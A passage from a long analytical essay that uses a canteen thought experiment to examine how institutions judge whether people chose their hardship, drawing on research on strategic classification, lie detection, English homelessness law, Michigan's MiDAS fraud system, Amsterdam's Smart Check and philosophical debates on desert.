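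The outcome could easily be worse. If Ines's disorder makes walking painful and raises her cost to 0.5, she stays away and only the two people with trained palates get the menu. The canteen might look for an ordeal that suits her better, such as a month of plain rice, which she could find a relief and Joel could hate. But the diner who grew up in his parents' restaurant would find the rice just as bad as Joel does. Ordeals sort people by how hard they find the ordeal and how much they value the help, so they can reveal a person's history only if it has affected one of those.

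### Data that people leave behind

Everything so far requires someone to produce a document, answer a question or walk to a counter. A system could instead use data that already exist, such as card payments, messages and conversations with an AI assistant.

Chat logs are the most tempting of these because they may record motives, and Joel and Lena differ only in their motives. If Lena once asked an assistant how to develop a demanding palate so that the lunch planner would favour her, her question is close to a stated plan, though it might be a joke. It is good evidence only if she wasn't writing with the canteen in mind. Once she knows that the canteen reads the logs, she can ask a friend instead and fill her own logs with praise for French cooking.

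Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. A rule sorts people by their recorded behaviour, and people who know the rule go to some trouble to change their behaviour and get a better result. A designer can plan for this. Suppose the canteen believes that people who buy gourmet food more than 10 times a year have probably trained their palates. Diners can hide a purchase by paying cash, and they think it worth hiding up to three to keep their full weight. With a limit of 10 recorded purchases, everyone who makes up to 13 keeps full weight. If the canteen lowers the limit to 7, people who make 8, 9 or 10 purchases hide enough to stay within it. People who make 11 or more would have to hide at least four, which they don't think is worthwhile, so only those who make 10 or fewer keep full weight, as the canteen intended.

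But a diner with 9 purchases who doesn't know about the trick, or thinks it dishonest, now fails. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) objects to the standard model for this reason. Stable rules may exist only if everybody is perfectly strategic, and the rules that look best under that assumption can do extreme harm if people behave in other plausible ways.

### Why higher stakes make a signal less informative

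People also differ in how good they are at gaming a rule. Because of this, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information*, higher stakes make people's behaviour reveal more about their ability to game the rule and less about how they would otherwise have behaved.

A second paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), uses a simple version of the model:

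x = η + m·β·γ

In the canteen, x could be a score, calculated from purchase records, for how ordinary a diner's past tastes look. The natural score, η, is the score the diner would have if nothing depended on the records. Gaming ability, γ, is how readily the diner alters their records, and m is how easy the records are to alter in general. The canteen chooses β, which sets how strongly a diner's influence depends on x.

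Suppose that m = 1 and that η and γ are unrelated and vary equally between people. The share of the variation in x that reflects natural behaviour is then 1/(1 + β²), which is 80% at β = 0.5, 50% at β = 1 and 20% at β = 2. The records therefore become less informative about natural behaviour as the canteen relies on them more.

To work out how much the canteen should rely on them, suppose it wants each person's allocation, βx plus a constant, to be as close as possible to η. In this special case, if the constant corrects for the average amount of gaming, the average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴.

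| What the canteen does | β | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the records | 0 | 1 |
| Uses them as if nobody will react | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps re-estimating until the rule fits the behaviour it produces | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best β | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A canteen that failed to account for gaming would do no better than one that discarded the records. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that a planner who wants accuracy should commit to using the data less than the data seem to justify. With β at 0.59, the statistics would support a β of 0.74, but if the canteen raised it, people would game the records more.

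This is a problem for a responsibility filter, which has to cut people's weight by a large amount if the objective strongly favours the worst-off. With so much at stake, most people would change what their records show. Other uses of the same data can make the problem worse. Frankel and Kartik find that when additional observers see people's actions, the existing observers can end up with worse information. If a health insurer also read the purchase records, diners would have another reason to pay cash.

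### An experiment with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports an experiment on how people respond to such rules, with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones, much as digital lenders in the region do when they calculate credit scores. In some weeks participants had no incentive to change their behaviour, so the researchers could observe what they normally did. In other weeks the app paid them to change one randomly chosen habit, such as how many texts they sent, which showed how hard each habit was to change. The number of texts people sent was 49 times more responsive to payment than the number of people they called during the working day.

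The app then offered participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if it classified them from their phone use as having some characteristic, such as a high income. Some of the rules it used were standard statistical ones. Others used measurements of how hard each habit was to fake, and put less weight on the easy ones. Telling people exactly how a rule worked reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23%, but that of the adjusted rules by only 9.3%.

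So designers can make a rule much harder to game if they can run experiments to measure how hard faking is. The canteen would have to pay diners to fake different histories and see how they did it. It would also need records that predict something when no one is gaming the rule. Even with no gaming, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income among these participants.

The experiment also supports the idea that some people are much better at gaming than others. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A filter using such data would favour whoever is better at gaming it, which could well be Lena rather than Ines.

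The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. In a simulation in the 2020 paper, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.27 before people reacted to it and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining cut the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4, but took about a thousand rounds to come close to the 1.94 that the adjusted rule achieved from the start. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate the problem, so the exact sizes mean little, but a real canteen would misjudge its diners throughout those early rounds.

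### Guessing what the machine wants

Keeping the rule secret doesn't keep behaviour natural either. When the Kenyan participants knew what the app was trying to guess but not how, 61% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the opposite direction from what the rule rewarded. They were trying to look rich or clever but misjudged how such people use their phones.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found a more consistent pattern across 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them, because they believed an AI would value this. In one study, participants rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when a person was and 5.85 when an AI was. If an employer had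 accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have got the job only under AI assessment.

People's beliefs about the algorithm drove the effect. Goergen and colleagues asked some people to think of reasons why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Those people then presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people assessed by a human. Promising that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

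The people in these studies chose which side of themselves to show, and didn't need to lie. Diners could do the same when an AI asks how they came to dislike lunch. One who thinks an AI will give more weight to medical explanations may emphasize a sensitive stomach and leave out the tasting holidays. Another diner with the same history may guess differently, and the filter would treat the two as though their histories differed.

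### Lie detection

Models built to detect lies from the wording of statements are right 74.4% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. This figure comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which combined the results of 3,653 models. Methods that rely on people to code statements by hand are about 70% accurate, and large language models have not improved on simpler programs.

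That could still be useful as one clue among many, but it is poor grounds for a verdict. Suppose 20 of 100 claimants are lying and the detector is right 74.4% of the time about both liars and honest people. It would flag about 15 liars and 20 honest claimants, so more than half of those flagged would be telling the truth. If the canteen used the detector instead of an investigator, the average loss to honest claimants under the audit formula would be 0.256/0.744, or 34% of the benefit.

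The canteen would probably do worse than this. Only about one in eight of the research reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, and models were less accurate on data from a different source than their training data. Most of the research also looked at complete fabrications, such as fake reviews, whereas everything Joel says about his meals could be true except his reason for disliking them.

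General-purpose language models can do much worse. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), they were right 54.6% of the time. The share of statements they judged to be true ranged from 32% to 88%, depending on which theory of deception the researchers had given them. A designer could therefore make the canteen judge most statements true or most false by choosing a different theory. Language models can also help liars. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that an automated detector missed most lies once a language model had reworded them.

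Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether people believe what they say. A gourmet who sincerely but wrongly remembers always having cared about food would pass.

### Records from before the filter

Records from before anyone had heard of the filter are more reliable because nobody had a reason to falsify them. The Kenyan researchers used the same reasoning when they measured natural behaviour in weeks without rewards. The canteen's old order histories might show that Joel ate the ordinary menu happily until a particular spring and then stopped.

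People had a reason to look dissatisfied from the moment they learned that the planner favours the least satisfied, which could be years before anyone proposed a filter. Ratings collected in between may already reflect Karim's lies and Lena's training. To show that Lena once liked ordinary food, the canteen needs records from before she knew about the egalitarian objective.

Such records cover fewer of the current employees each year. If 15% of employees leave each year, only 44% of the original diners will remain after five years, and their replacements will have no such records with the canteen. The old records also can't show how anyone acquired a taste later. The company can't count on collecting new ones, because after the first filter employees may expect another and start to watch what they buy.

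A canteen without clean records could try to estimate how people would have behaved without the rule. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes a method for when a rule is already in use. The designers vary at random how much each kind of behaviour counts, measure how people respond, and subtract the predicted manipulation from what they observe. In the canteen, they would decide at random how much some people's records affect their lunch. The resulting estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than one based on direct observation of natural behaviour.

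The people the filter should protect may also have the fewest records. Joel's training produced dated invoices, bookings and photographs. Ines has been ill since childhood, so the canteen can't compare records from before and after she became ill, and she has a diagnosis only if she could see a doctor who recognised the disorder. People who are poor or ill may also leave less digital data. Even the Kenyan experiment included only people who owned a smartphone and could travel to the research centre in Nairobi.

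The canteen might therefore treat diners as having a disorder unless its records show that they trained their palates. This would work quite well at first. Suppose that, of the 100 diners from before, 30 have a disorder and 70 trained, and that 56 of those who trained left a trace. Of the 44 diners without a trace, 30 have a disorder, or 68%. Once people learn what the canteen looks for, perhaps only 10 of those who train will leave a trace, and only a third of the 90 diners without one will have a disorder. The filter will still penalise the 10 who didn't think to hide their training, but Lena is unlikely to be among them.

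## Public bodies that already judge whether hardship was chosen

Public bodies have made similar judgements for decades, using investigators, legal powers and courts. English councils decide whether people caused their own homelessness, and US officials decide whether people who say they can't work are really disabled. Michigan let a computer decide whether unemployed people had lied, and Amsterdam tested a model that picked which welfare applicants to investigate. These bodies deal with dated events, present illness and false statements, which should be easier to establish than whether Joel chose his tastes, but they still make many mistakes.

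### Intentional homelessness in England

English councils owe less help to people who became homeless "intentionally". Under section 191 of the Housing Act 1996, in *Part VII Homelessness*, the person must have lost their home because of something they deliberately did or failed to do. The home must also have been available to them and reasonable for them to stay in. Someone who sells a house they were in no danger of losing may meet this test, but a tenant who missed the rent because a benefit payment was late generally doesn't.

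An act done in good faith doesn't count as deliberate if the person was unaware of a relevant fact. Under the government's *Homelessness code of guidance for local authorities*, the ignorance doesn't have to be reasonable. For example, a tenant might leave when her landlord gives her notice because she doesn't know she can stay until a court orders her out. This rule is more lenient than the luck egalitarian condition that people answer for what they should have expected. A canteen that applied the English rule would excuse Joel if he honestly didn't know that tasting courses can spoil ordinary food, even if everyone else on the course did.

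Section 191 also covers people who behave like Lena. A tenant counts as intentionally homeless if she arranges for her landlord to make her leave so that she qualifies for help, but only if there is no other good reason for her homelessness, such as overcrowding. So the law resolves many cases of mixed motives in the applicant's favour. A similar rule in the canteen might spare Lena if she had also wanted the pleasure of fine food.

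The council generally bears the burden of proof, though it may assume that an applicant went along with a partner's conduct unless there is material suggesting otherwise. It must give applicants a chance to explain what they did, and it can't rely on hearsay to find that they colluded with a landlord. If they lost their home years ago and the facts are unclear, the council may be unable to find that they became homeless intentionally. Councils can't adopt general policies that define in advance which circumstances count as intentional. A filter that applied one formula to every diner would probably break that rule.

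The finding isn't permanent either. A period in settled housing usually breaks the link with the earlier choice, and a later event can also break it if it would have made the person homeless anyway. An English council might therefore excuse Joel if he would soon have picked up the same taste from his brother.

Councils in England find few households intentionally homeless. *Statutory homelessness in England* (2026) reports that councils made 24,350 decisions in the last three months of 2025 about the main housing duty, which applies when earlier help has not worked. They accepted 16,290 households and found 1,040, or 4.3%, intentionally homeless. Most of the rest were not in a priority group. Of the households that met every other condition, 6% were found intentionally homeless. These households were not owed the main duty, but they had been entitled to the earlier help, and the council still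 had to give them advice and somewhere to stay while they looked for a home.

It is much harder to find out how often councils get this wrong. An applicant has 21 days to request an internal review, according to Shelter's *Internal review requests*. A more senior person who took no part in the original decision carries out the review. The official figures left out these reviews when JUSTICE examined data from 2019 for *Solving Housing Disputes*. Bancroft (2024), in *The homeless families refused housing help by under-pressure councils*, obtained figures from 179 councils and found that 28% of people who requested a review in 2023 succeeded. That figure covers every kind of housing review, including complaints about unsuitable flats. Coventry City Council, which published separate figures for intentional homelessness, received 26 requests for review in 2019/20, overturned 6 decisions and upheld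 7. Applicants therefore succeeded in 23% of requests, or 46% of the cases with one of those two outcomes.

Neither rate measures how often councils decide wrongly, because many people don't know they can ask for a review, and someone whom the council wrongly cleared has no reason to ask for one. One woman who did ask, whom Bancroft calls Margaret, had lost her home through a "no-fault" eviction. Her council found her and her children intentionally homeless, and she needed help from the charity Shelter to overturn the decision.

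Councils have a definite event to investigate. Unlike a change in someone's palate, the loss of a home happens on a particular date, and there is usually a tenancy agreement, a notice and a landlord who remembers it.

### Disability and feigned symptoms

US disability benefits mostly depend on a person's present condition. Applicants need a medical condition that prevents substantial work and that either has lasted or is expected to last at least a year, or is expected to end in death. They must prove this with medical evidence. If they show that they can't do their old job, the government must then show that they could do other work.

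The US Social Security Administration usually doesn't consider how applicants for disability benefits became ill, but drug addiction and alcoholism have been an exception since 1996. Officials have to decide whether the person would still be disabled if they stopped drinking or taking drugs. A man whose drinking has permanently destroyed his liver can therefore qualify, because stopping now would not restore it. Officials don't have to decide whether he chose to start drinking. Under a 2013 ruling by the agency, an applicant with a mental disorder still qualifies if the evidence doesn't show that the disorder would improve enough to end the disability if they stopped drinking or taking drugs.

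Two well-known studies estimated how often decisions on disability benefits are wrong. In the 1960s the sociologist Saad Nagi had applicants re-examined by teams of doctors, psychologists and other specialists, who judged that about 19% of people awarded benefits could work and about 48% of those refused could not. In 2004 the economists Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust compared final decisions, after appeals, with what applicants had said in an unrelated survey about their ability to work. They estimated that about 20% of successful applicants were not disabled and about 60% of unsuccessful applicants were disabled.

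The second study assumes that the official decisions and the survey answers are both imperfect but unbiased measures of who is really disabled. If applicants exaggerated in the survey, perhaps to stay consistent with their claims, the 60% figure is too high. Still, the two studies used different methods, and both found that refusals were wrong more often than awards. A canteen that required medical proof from Ines could expect a similar pattern of errors.

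Psychologists have also developed tests to detect people who feign or exaggerate their symptoms. A typical one shows someone 50 drawings, then 50 pairs that each contain one of those drawings and a new one, and asks them to pick the one they saw before. The task looks hard, but most people with real memory problems do well at it, so a low score is suspicious. A score far below half is even more suspicious, because someone who guessed every time would get 15 or fewer right only about once in 300 attempts. A person who does that badly probably knows the right answers and is avoiding them.

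In 2011 Myriam Sollman and David Berry combined the research on five such tests. On average the tests detected 69% of people who were feigning or not trying, and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. In the audit calculation, honest claimants would lose about 14% of the benefit, less than half of what they would lose with automated lie detection. The accuracy figures may not hold for real claims, because many of the "fakers" were volunteers asked to pretend.

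Testing Karim this way would require a task that seems harder for people who hate the soup than for people who like it, but isn't. No such task is obvious, and the test would detect only feigning anyway.

### How Michigan's computer inferred intent

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. Fraud requires intent, so an overpayment alone did not prove it. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS handled the intent requirement.

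When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who used the agency's website had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If they didn't reply in time, the system recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. If they did reply, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant also indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether someone had misled the agency on purpose.

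The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, faced a penalty of $28,380 on an alleged overpayment of $7,095. In practice the burden of proof was on claimants, some of whom did not know they were under suspicion.

People could be silent for innocent reasons, as with the diners who showed no diagnosis. Cahoo had stopped claiming benefits and wasn't reading the messages in her online account. Another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, had moved house before the agency posted her questionnaire. She accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. Consultants had advised the agency to make clear that replying wasn't voluntary, yet its new form no longer warned people that silence would lead to a finding of fraud.

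The agency later reviewed every fraud finding from this period that the claimant had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the original finding was made | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, with an investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |

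Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of these findings. The higher figure of 93%, which is often quoted, comes from an earlier, partial review in which the agency reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades in *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

In most of the cases that the agency reversed, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The computer had often correctly detected a problem with the claim but wrongly attributed it to fraud. The canteen would make the same mistake if it treated Joel's tasting course as proof that he meant to become hard to please.

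In other cases even the overpayment was an artefact of averaging. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her about $460 in every week, so she seems to have hidden wages while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reported that this practice was the reason for 72% of 6,872 reversals in cases where staff had been involved. After the US Department of Labor disallowed it, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often difficult to get. Some of these people may really have hidden wages, since a reversal shows only that the evidence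 didn't support the finding.

MiDAS also often accused people without all the information it needed. GovTech's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, that point to a fault in importing data as the cause.

### What better procedure could have fixed

The agency reasoned badly when it inferred intent from silence and averaged wages. It also failed to tell people properly what it had decided and how to challenge it. Its notices explained why it thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the claimant had lied. They gave the 30-day limit for appeals without mentioning that people with a good reason could appeal later. Many claimants found out only after the deadline.

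As a result, few cases reached a judge. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%, and most of the unappealed findings turned out to be unsupported. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of successful appeals could have missed nearly all of these errors. English review figures may have the same weakness, but nobody has rechecked the unchallenged decisions.

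Better notices would have prevented many of the findings based on a claimant's failure to reply. They would not have helped someone who replied promptly but ticked the wrong box, or whose wages the agency had spread over the wrong weeks. In those cases the agency needed better evidence. Reviewers got that evidence by contacting the claimant in 15% of the reversals in the staff-assisted cases.

Adding a person to the process is not enough either. The agency reversed 44% of findings in which an investigator had been involved, about half the rate for the computer alone. But the investigators may have received different kinds of cases, so their involvement may not explain the whole difference. Staff could also apply the same decision rules as the computer. The consultants had recommended that an examiner review each of the system's suggestions, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval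 to disagree. The consultants had also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to accuse people of fraud, though in hindsight that reluctance looks like a useful safeguard.

Michigan stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) quotes the agency as saying that trained staff now decide every case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, led to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance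 Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people will share the settlement.

The courts did not always side with claimants. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). That ruling concerned the supervisors' legal liability and doesn't change the results of the agency's own review.

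### Choosing whom to investigate in Amsterdam

Amsterdam planned its system, Smart Check, much more carefully. The city already investigated some welfare applicants, and in more than half of those investigations it found nothing wrong. It hoped a model could choose whom to investigate better than its caseworkers did. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 facts, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace back to particular facts.

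Smart Check flagged applications for possible investigation but did not determine whether anyone had lied. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided whether to pay. A wrong flag could therefore lead to delays, requests for bank records or a home visit, but could not by itself stop someone's benefits.

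The city decided that people from different groups should be equally likely to face a wrongful investigation. The first version of the model failed this test in 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though it didn't use nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

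To correct the model, the designers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whom investigators had found to have made significant errors, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones. Afterwards, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. This correction added no new information about who had really made errors. It adjusted the model to past cases and was not guaranteed to work for new applicants.

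The city tried the corrected model on live applications from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had expected the model to outperform its staff and cause fewer unnecessary investigations, but concluded that it was still neither fair nor effective enough. The whole project ended in autumn 2024, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI* by Lighthouse Reports.

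A council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the plan from the start, arguing in part that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. If a model were as accurate as the tests for feigned symptoms, it would catch about 21 of the 30 fraudulent applications in every 1,000 and flag 97 honest ones. Smart Check screened for serious errors of any kind, which are more common than fraud, so its figures would be better. The council's argument applies more directly to a filter aimed at people like Lena, who are probably rare.

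The bias tests could show that the model treated groups differently, but they were less reliable for measuring how often it was right. The analysis by Lighthouse Reports counted a flag as wrong if the application didn't warrant further investigation. When the model didn't flag someone, the analysis checked whether human caseworkers agreed, and the city knew that those caseworkers had biases too.

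Even so, some parts of Amsterdam's process worked. The city measured its existing practice before replacing it, limited the trial to a few months, and abandoned the model when the results were poor. Michigan, by contrast, used its system for nearly two years before turning off the automatic decisions. Amsterdam also let journalists check the results without giving them private data. They sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real records and returned only the totals.

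A canteen could copy these precautions, but it would have trouble getting the training data. Amsterdam's investigators could compare an application with a bank statement, so most past cases had an answer for the model to learn from, even if it was sometimes wrong. A similar model for the canteen would need data on a few thousand diners whose reasons for disliking lunch were already known.

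## Whether an uncertain judgement should reduce a complaint's weight

Suppose the canteen found such data and trained a model on them. The model detects 70% of the complaints that people chose and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, and one complaint in ten is chosen. Out of 1,000 complaints, the model would give these results:

| | Chosen | Not chosen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 180 | 250 |
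| Not flagged | 30 | 720 | 750 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 28% of the complaints the model flags as chosen really are, because unchosen complaints are nine times as common and the model wrongly flags a fifth of them.

If chosen complaints deserve less weight, a planner that ignored everyone's history would treat 900 of the 1,000 complaints correctly. A planner that cut the weight of every flagged complaint would treat only 790 correctly. The canteen could make the model more cautious, so that it detected 40% of chosen complaints and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It would then flag 85 complaints, of which 47% would be chosen. A planner that cut the weight of those 85 would treat 895 complaints correctly, still fewer than if it ignored history.

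### How sure the canteen would have to be

Counting mistakes in this way treats both kinds as equally bad. Let H be the harm of cutting the weight of an unchosen complaint, and K the harm of leaving a chosen complaint at full weight. If the probability that a complaint is chosen is p, cutting its weight does less harm on average when

p·K > (1 − p)·H, or p > H/(H + K)

The canteen could wrongly cut the weight of an unchosen complaint or leave a chosen one at full weight. If these mistakes are equally harmful, it should cut the weight only when p, the probability that the complaint was chosen, is above 50%. If wrongly cutting is twice as harmful, p has to be above 67%. When p is 28%, a cut makes sense only if leaving a chosen complaint at full weight is more than 2.6 times as harmful as cutting an unchosen one.

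The answer also depends on how common chosen complaints are. A flag from the original model raises the odds that a complaint is chosen by a factor of 3.5 (0.7/0.2). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the canteen should act on a flag only when at least 22% of all complaints are chosen. If wrongly cutting a complaint's weight is twice as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 36%.

The canteen could also make smaller cuts. If a chosen complaint deserved no weight, it could give flagged complaints a weight of 0.72 and the others 0.96, since 4% of unflagged complaints are chosen. These weights minimise the average squared error. The cuts would add up to 100 full weights, the same as the number of chosen complaints, but about 79 of those 100 (180 × 0.28 + 720 × 0.04) would come from people who had not chosen their dissatisfaction.

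### Which mistake is worse

In *Social Justice* (2011), the philosopher Matt Zwolinski argues that keeping undeserving people off welfare will probably keep some deserving people off it too, and that most plausible moral views treat the second result as much worse. The economist Bryan Caplan replies in *Moral Risk-Aversion and the Deserving Poor* that nobody lives by this rule unless someone else is paying. He says people refuse to give beggars money because the beggars might spend it on alcohol, and so risk turning away someone who deserves help.

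Caplan's reply shows how people behave, but it doesn't establish which mistake is worse. It still applies to the canteen, because when the planner is generous to some people, others get less for lunch.

Arneson's *Egalitarianism and the Undeserving Poor* (1997) gives a reason for Zwolinski's ranking. An egalitarian's main aim is to help people who are badly off, so leaving some of them out is generally worse than including people who aren't. Arneson allows an exception when including too many people leaves the neediest worse served. A shared menu could easily be such a case. If Joel wants rich food and Ines can only digest plain food, any influence Joel keeps over the menu may leave her with less she can eat.

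Goodin (2009) tests the importance of fault with another example in *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare*. A reckless driver and the innocent driver he hit arrive with identical injuries at a small hospital with one operating theatre. Perhaps the doctor may treat the innocent driver first. But Goodin thinks most people would want the reckless driver treated first if his injuries were much worse. On this view, fault can decide who gets priority when needs are equal, but it can't justify cutting someone's weight to 1/16.

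He also thinks any penalty should be proportional to the fault. Courts once refused all damages to people whose own carelessness had contributed even slightly to their injuries. Most now reduce the damages according to each side's share of the blame. Suppose Joel would have scored the soup 0.5 if he had never trained his palate. His training then accounts for 0.3 of his dissatisfaction but not the other 0.5. A proportionate filter would still count that 0.5 as a complaint.

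### The argument that nobody has the information

Arneson begins his case against judging individuals with a comparison by Charles Murray, a conservative policy analyst. One man has worked steadily for years and loses his job when the plant closes. Another is healthy and refuses every job he is offered. Murray thinks it unjust to treat them alike, but Arneson says we don't yet know which of them is more deserving.

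A coarse-grained measure of deservingness scores people by how well they met some standard of conduct. A fine-grained measure also allows for how difficult and costly it was for each person to meet it. The steady worker may have found working easy, while the other man may have faced obstacles that would have defeated most people. Arneson's argument then has four steps:

1. If people should do better because they deserve to, only the fine-grained measure matters, since nobody chooses the genes and childhood that make good decisions easier or harder.
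2. Poor people have had more of these difficulties on average, so even if they score lower on the coarse-grained measure, they may be no less deserving than others.
3. Friends, relatives and workmates often can't tell how hard it was for someone to behave better, and neither can the person concerned. Officials know even less.
4. If we can't know whether people are deserving, we can't reasonably reward them for it.

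Arneson thinks that any plausible theory of justice should take responsibility into account, but that policy makers lack the information to do so person by person.

An AI system could have years of messages and purchases that Joel's friends never saw, but those records are mostly too coarse to weaken the third step. They could show that he took three tasting courses, but probably not how hard it would have been for him to refuse when his new colleagues all went. One objection to the fourth step is that a probability of 28%, though not knowledge, is still information that the canteen may have a reason to use.

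Goodin puts more weight on the frequency of errors. Any rule will refuse some deserving people and accept some undeserving ones, and reducing one error almost always increases the other. He says we should demand great accuracy before depriving destitute people of their last source of support, and that benefit offices can't achieve it. This argument is weaker for a canteen, where a mistake leads to a bad lunch rather than destitution, and would be much stronger for a system that allocated emergency housing.

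He adds that officials should become more lenient when times are hard, although they face pressure to do the opposite. Suppose the canteen's kitchen gets worse and complaints double to 2,000, while the number of chosen ones stays at 100. The same model would flag 70 of the chosen complaints and 380 of the rest, so only 16% of flagged complaints would be chosen. A manager alarmed by the increase might filter complaints more strictly even though the model's flags had become less reliable.

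Goodin would rather not ask who is at fault. He points to injured workers in the United States, who once had to show in court that their employers were to blame. The families of workers killed in accidents received eight months' pay on average, and 40% received nothing. Compulsory insurance replaced that system and pays for an injury whoever caused it. Goodin doubts that blame is any easier to assign for poverty than for an accident such as a fall from a ladder.

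### Acting on an educated guess

Even a complete record of Joel's life would not show whether people are ever responsible for what they do. Hard determinists think earlier causes determine all our actions, so nobody is responsible for any of them. Libertarians, in the sense used in this debate, think people sometimes act freely and that earlier causes don't determine those actions. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even for actions that earlier causes determined. Roemer, a compatibilist, generally holds people responsible for what they decide calmly and consciously, though he accepts that science may eventually explain those decisions by circumstances.

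The economist Marc Fleurbaey worried that egalitarianism would be powerless in practice if it were "held hostage by metaphysics". Knight (2006), in *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that a government can act on an educated guess. If hard determinism is true, luck egalitarians should want everyone to end up equal. A government that always equalises outcomes therefore acts as if it were certain of hard determinism, unless it has another moral reason to equalise them. Knight thinks it should also give weight to the possibility that hard determinism is false.

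In his example, A and B each have 15 units of advantage and C has 69. A is poor because of decisions that C avoided, while B acted just as C did but was unlucky.

| Assumption | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism is true | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Libertarianism or compatibilism is true | 15 | 42 | 42 |
| All three theories are equally likely | 21 | 39 | 39 |
| Hard determinism is twice as likely as the other two combined | 27 | 36 | 36 |

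Knight suggests that a committee of experts on free will could estimate the probabilities. Roemer would let each society apply its own view of responsibility, but Knight thinks most people know too little about the subject and may be swayed by stereotypes or self-interest.

Dividing the bet answers Fleurbaey's worry that we would have to wait for philosophers to agree. But Knight's average treats giving A too little as no worse than giving him too much. If we instead minimise the expected squared error and weight a shortfall for A four times as heavily as an excess, his share rises from 21 to 27, even when all three theories are equally likely.

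In the example, we also know what A did, but the canteen would not know what Joel did. The two doubts compound. If there is a 28% chance that a flagged complaint was chosen in the everyday sense, and a two-thirds chance that such choices make people responsible, the probability that the person is responsible for the complaint is only about 19%. Cutting its weight then makes sense only if giving full weight to a complaint the person is responsible for is more than 4.4 times as bad as cutting the weight of one they are not responsible for.

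### Whether rough judgements are better than none

Fleurbaey also argued that better information may not bring a policy closer to the luck egalitarian ideal. Knight and Knight accept this in *Equality and Information* (2012). They imagine a man, Smith, who has 20 units and is responsible for half of them, so he should keep 10. Suppose a ministry thinks he has 22 units and is responsible for 55% of them. It decides that he is entitled to 12.1, takes away 9.9 and leaves him with 10.1, which is almost right. If the ministry then corrects the 55% to 50% but still thinks he has 22 units, it takes away 11 and leaves him with 9, which is further from the 10 he should keep.

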